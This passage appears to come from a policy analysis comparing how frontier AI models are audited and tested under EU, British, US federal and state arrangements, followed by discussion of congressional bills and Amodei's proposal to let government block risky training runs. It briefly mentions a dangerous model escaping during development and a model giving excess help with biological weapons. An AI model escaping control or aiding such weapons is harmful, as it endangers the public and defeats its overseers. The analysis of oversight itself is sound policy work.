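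The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how willing the Commission is to use its powers. A forced evaluation will usually follow a request for documents, and perhaps discussions with the company, so the process is likely to be slow for an industry that replaces its models several times a year.

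### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of Article 92, so AISI can test models only if developers agree. Anthropic broke no law when it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI first. A developer that refused testing by both AISI and the EU would risk a large fine from the EU but only bad publicity in Britain. AISI has nevertheless done far more publicly reported testing than the EU.

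American agencies also test models by agreement before release. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump signed the order behind this arrangement on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy because of his concerns about it. The White House has not published the testing framework. Because the testing is separate from the accord, a company could pass its auditor's review without any federal agency having seen the model, or the other way round.

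### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who audits | Who chooses them | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Outside auditor or evaluator, after an internal team | Developer | Presumably the developer | None specified | Board committee | The board sees to repairs; no legal penalty |
| US testing before release | Federal agencies | Government | Mostly government | None; developers may offer up to 30 days | Government and developer | No published rule |
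| California, SB 53 | Developer; outsiders optional | Developer | Developer | None for outsiders | Public sees a summary; the state gets some reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Designated verifiers and registered auditors | State decides who qualifies | Probably the client | Depends on the law behind the audit | Depends on the law behind the audit | Unregistered auditors barred from 2029 |
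| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer; outsiders optional | Developer | Developer | None for outsiders | Public sees a summary; a state office gets reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | AI Office or experts it appoints | Commission | Commission | Model interface, other technical means and source code, on demand | Commission and developer | Fines up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal |
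| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Developer | Developer | Best version, its reasoning, and one with few safeguards | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Weakens the developer's case that it obeys the Act |
| Britain | AISI | Government, if the developer agrees | Government, with some free computing | None | AISI and developer; some results published | Publicity only |

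The differences matter most when a test finds a problem. For example, an outside tester might find, ten days before a launch, that a model gives more help with biological weapons than the developer's policy allows.

Under the accord, the tester reports to the board committee, which has to make sure the company deals with the problem. If the committee decides that an extra filter is enough, the launch can go ahead, and the public need never hear about the problem. In California, the company would break the law if it released the model when its published framework required holding it back, but it could amend the framework first or accept the penalty. It would also have to summarise its risk assessment when it released the model.

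In Europe, the tester's report should reach the AI Office, which could investigate and eventually restrict the model. The office would probably need more than ten days to do that, so the restriction would come after the launch. In Britain, AISI could warn ministers and help the company repair its safeguards. None of these arrangements routinely requires a public official to approve the model before anyone can use it, as the FAA must approve an aircraft.

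### Bills before Congress

A federal law could change the American rows of the table by strengthening the government's own evaluator or by requiring developers to accept outside evaluators.

A House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put CAISI into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress gave the centre for 2026.

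Obernolte called his bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. $20 million would pay for about 100 people and no computing, and $100 million for about 500 people, at the staff costs assumed earlier for a government team. The cap could matter as much as the money if it stops the centre from hiring the people who run the tests.

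The bill would mainly make CAISI permanent. The centre's testing is currently voluntary, so the bill would not by itself make developers hand over their models.

Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would add frontier safety rules but override many state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act. That would be a reasonable exchange if one national duty to accept audits replaced several state reporting rules, but a poor one if the state laws lapsed years before the federal rules took effect. Those two dates are the first thing to compare in the final text.

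The FRONTIER Act comes closer to being a law on outside evaluators. Leicht, who wants evaluators permanently based inside the developers, would use much of its language, including its idea that an "imminent risk of catastrophic harm" would justify government intervention. But he thinks the text needs to be more precise, and he would attach it to a bill with better political prospects, such as an unpublished draft by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. In September, he doubted that Congress would act in time, because midterm elections were coming and a divided government was likely to follow.

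Leicht also sets out what the administration could do without Congress. It could sign memoranda of understanding with evaluators, then contract with them, and perhaps turn some into federally funded research centres, which are private bodies that work closely with the government. Another possibility is a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would agree minimum standards, and the organisation would designate third parties to audit against them. Leicht reports that many observers expect such an organisation either not to be created or to be ineffective, with little enforcement power and some members working to weaken the standards.

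The accord resembles Leicht's approach in that the White House told companies what it wanted and they agreed without a law. But the accord's auditors report to the company's board, while Leicht's evaluators would have someone in government to call.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic in September and asked for much more in November. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation for frontier developers that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside the companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

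The power to block training goes beyond anything in the table. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model from its market, but it cannot easily undo the harm if a dangerous model escapes or a thief copies it during development. Stopping a training run would deal with that risk earlier. But the decision would rest on weaker evidence, because nobody can fully test a model that doesn't exist yet. Officials would have to rely on earlier models, the training plan and what the evaluators inside the company told them.

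The waiting period is easier to justify. METR needed about eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and eleven weeks is in the middle of Amodei's range. A wait that long would give evaluators time to return with new questions, as METR's investigators had to do at OpenAI.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The accusation deserves a serious answer because Anthropic can afford to house evaluators and wait three months, while a new company with one model and enough money for a year may not be able to. Anthropic also already works with the kind of evaluators the law would require. Desai, who favours stronger audits, warns that a process too expensive for smaller developers would leave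 gaps in the market.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Their support doesn't help his case much. The rivals may agree because the danger is real, but a critic would also expect them to agree if the rules favoured all of them.

A better reply is that the plan would burden the leading companies most. If the law set its thresholds by capability, as OpenAI has urged Congress to do, a start-up whose model is a year behind would not have to wait or get permission to train. A company seeking only to protect its position would have little reason to give a government a veto over its training runs, especially one that has been fighting it in court for much of the year.

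The charge would be much stronger against a law that let the leading developers choose the evaluators, write the standards or sit on the body that granted permission. Congress could avoid this by having a public body appoint the evaluators and by charging developers in proportion to their revenue. After June's dispute over access to two Anthropic models, Congress would also have to keep political pressure off whoever could block training, since officials could use a training ban to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Requiring written reasons for a ban and letting the developer appeal quickly to a court would reduce that danger.

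The law would also need to define a "much stronger" model. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to count. Basing the definition on the total gain since the last outside assessment would prevent this, but someone other than the developer would have to measure that gain.
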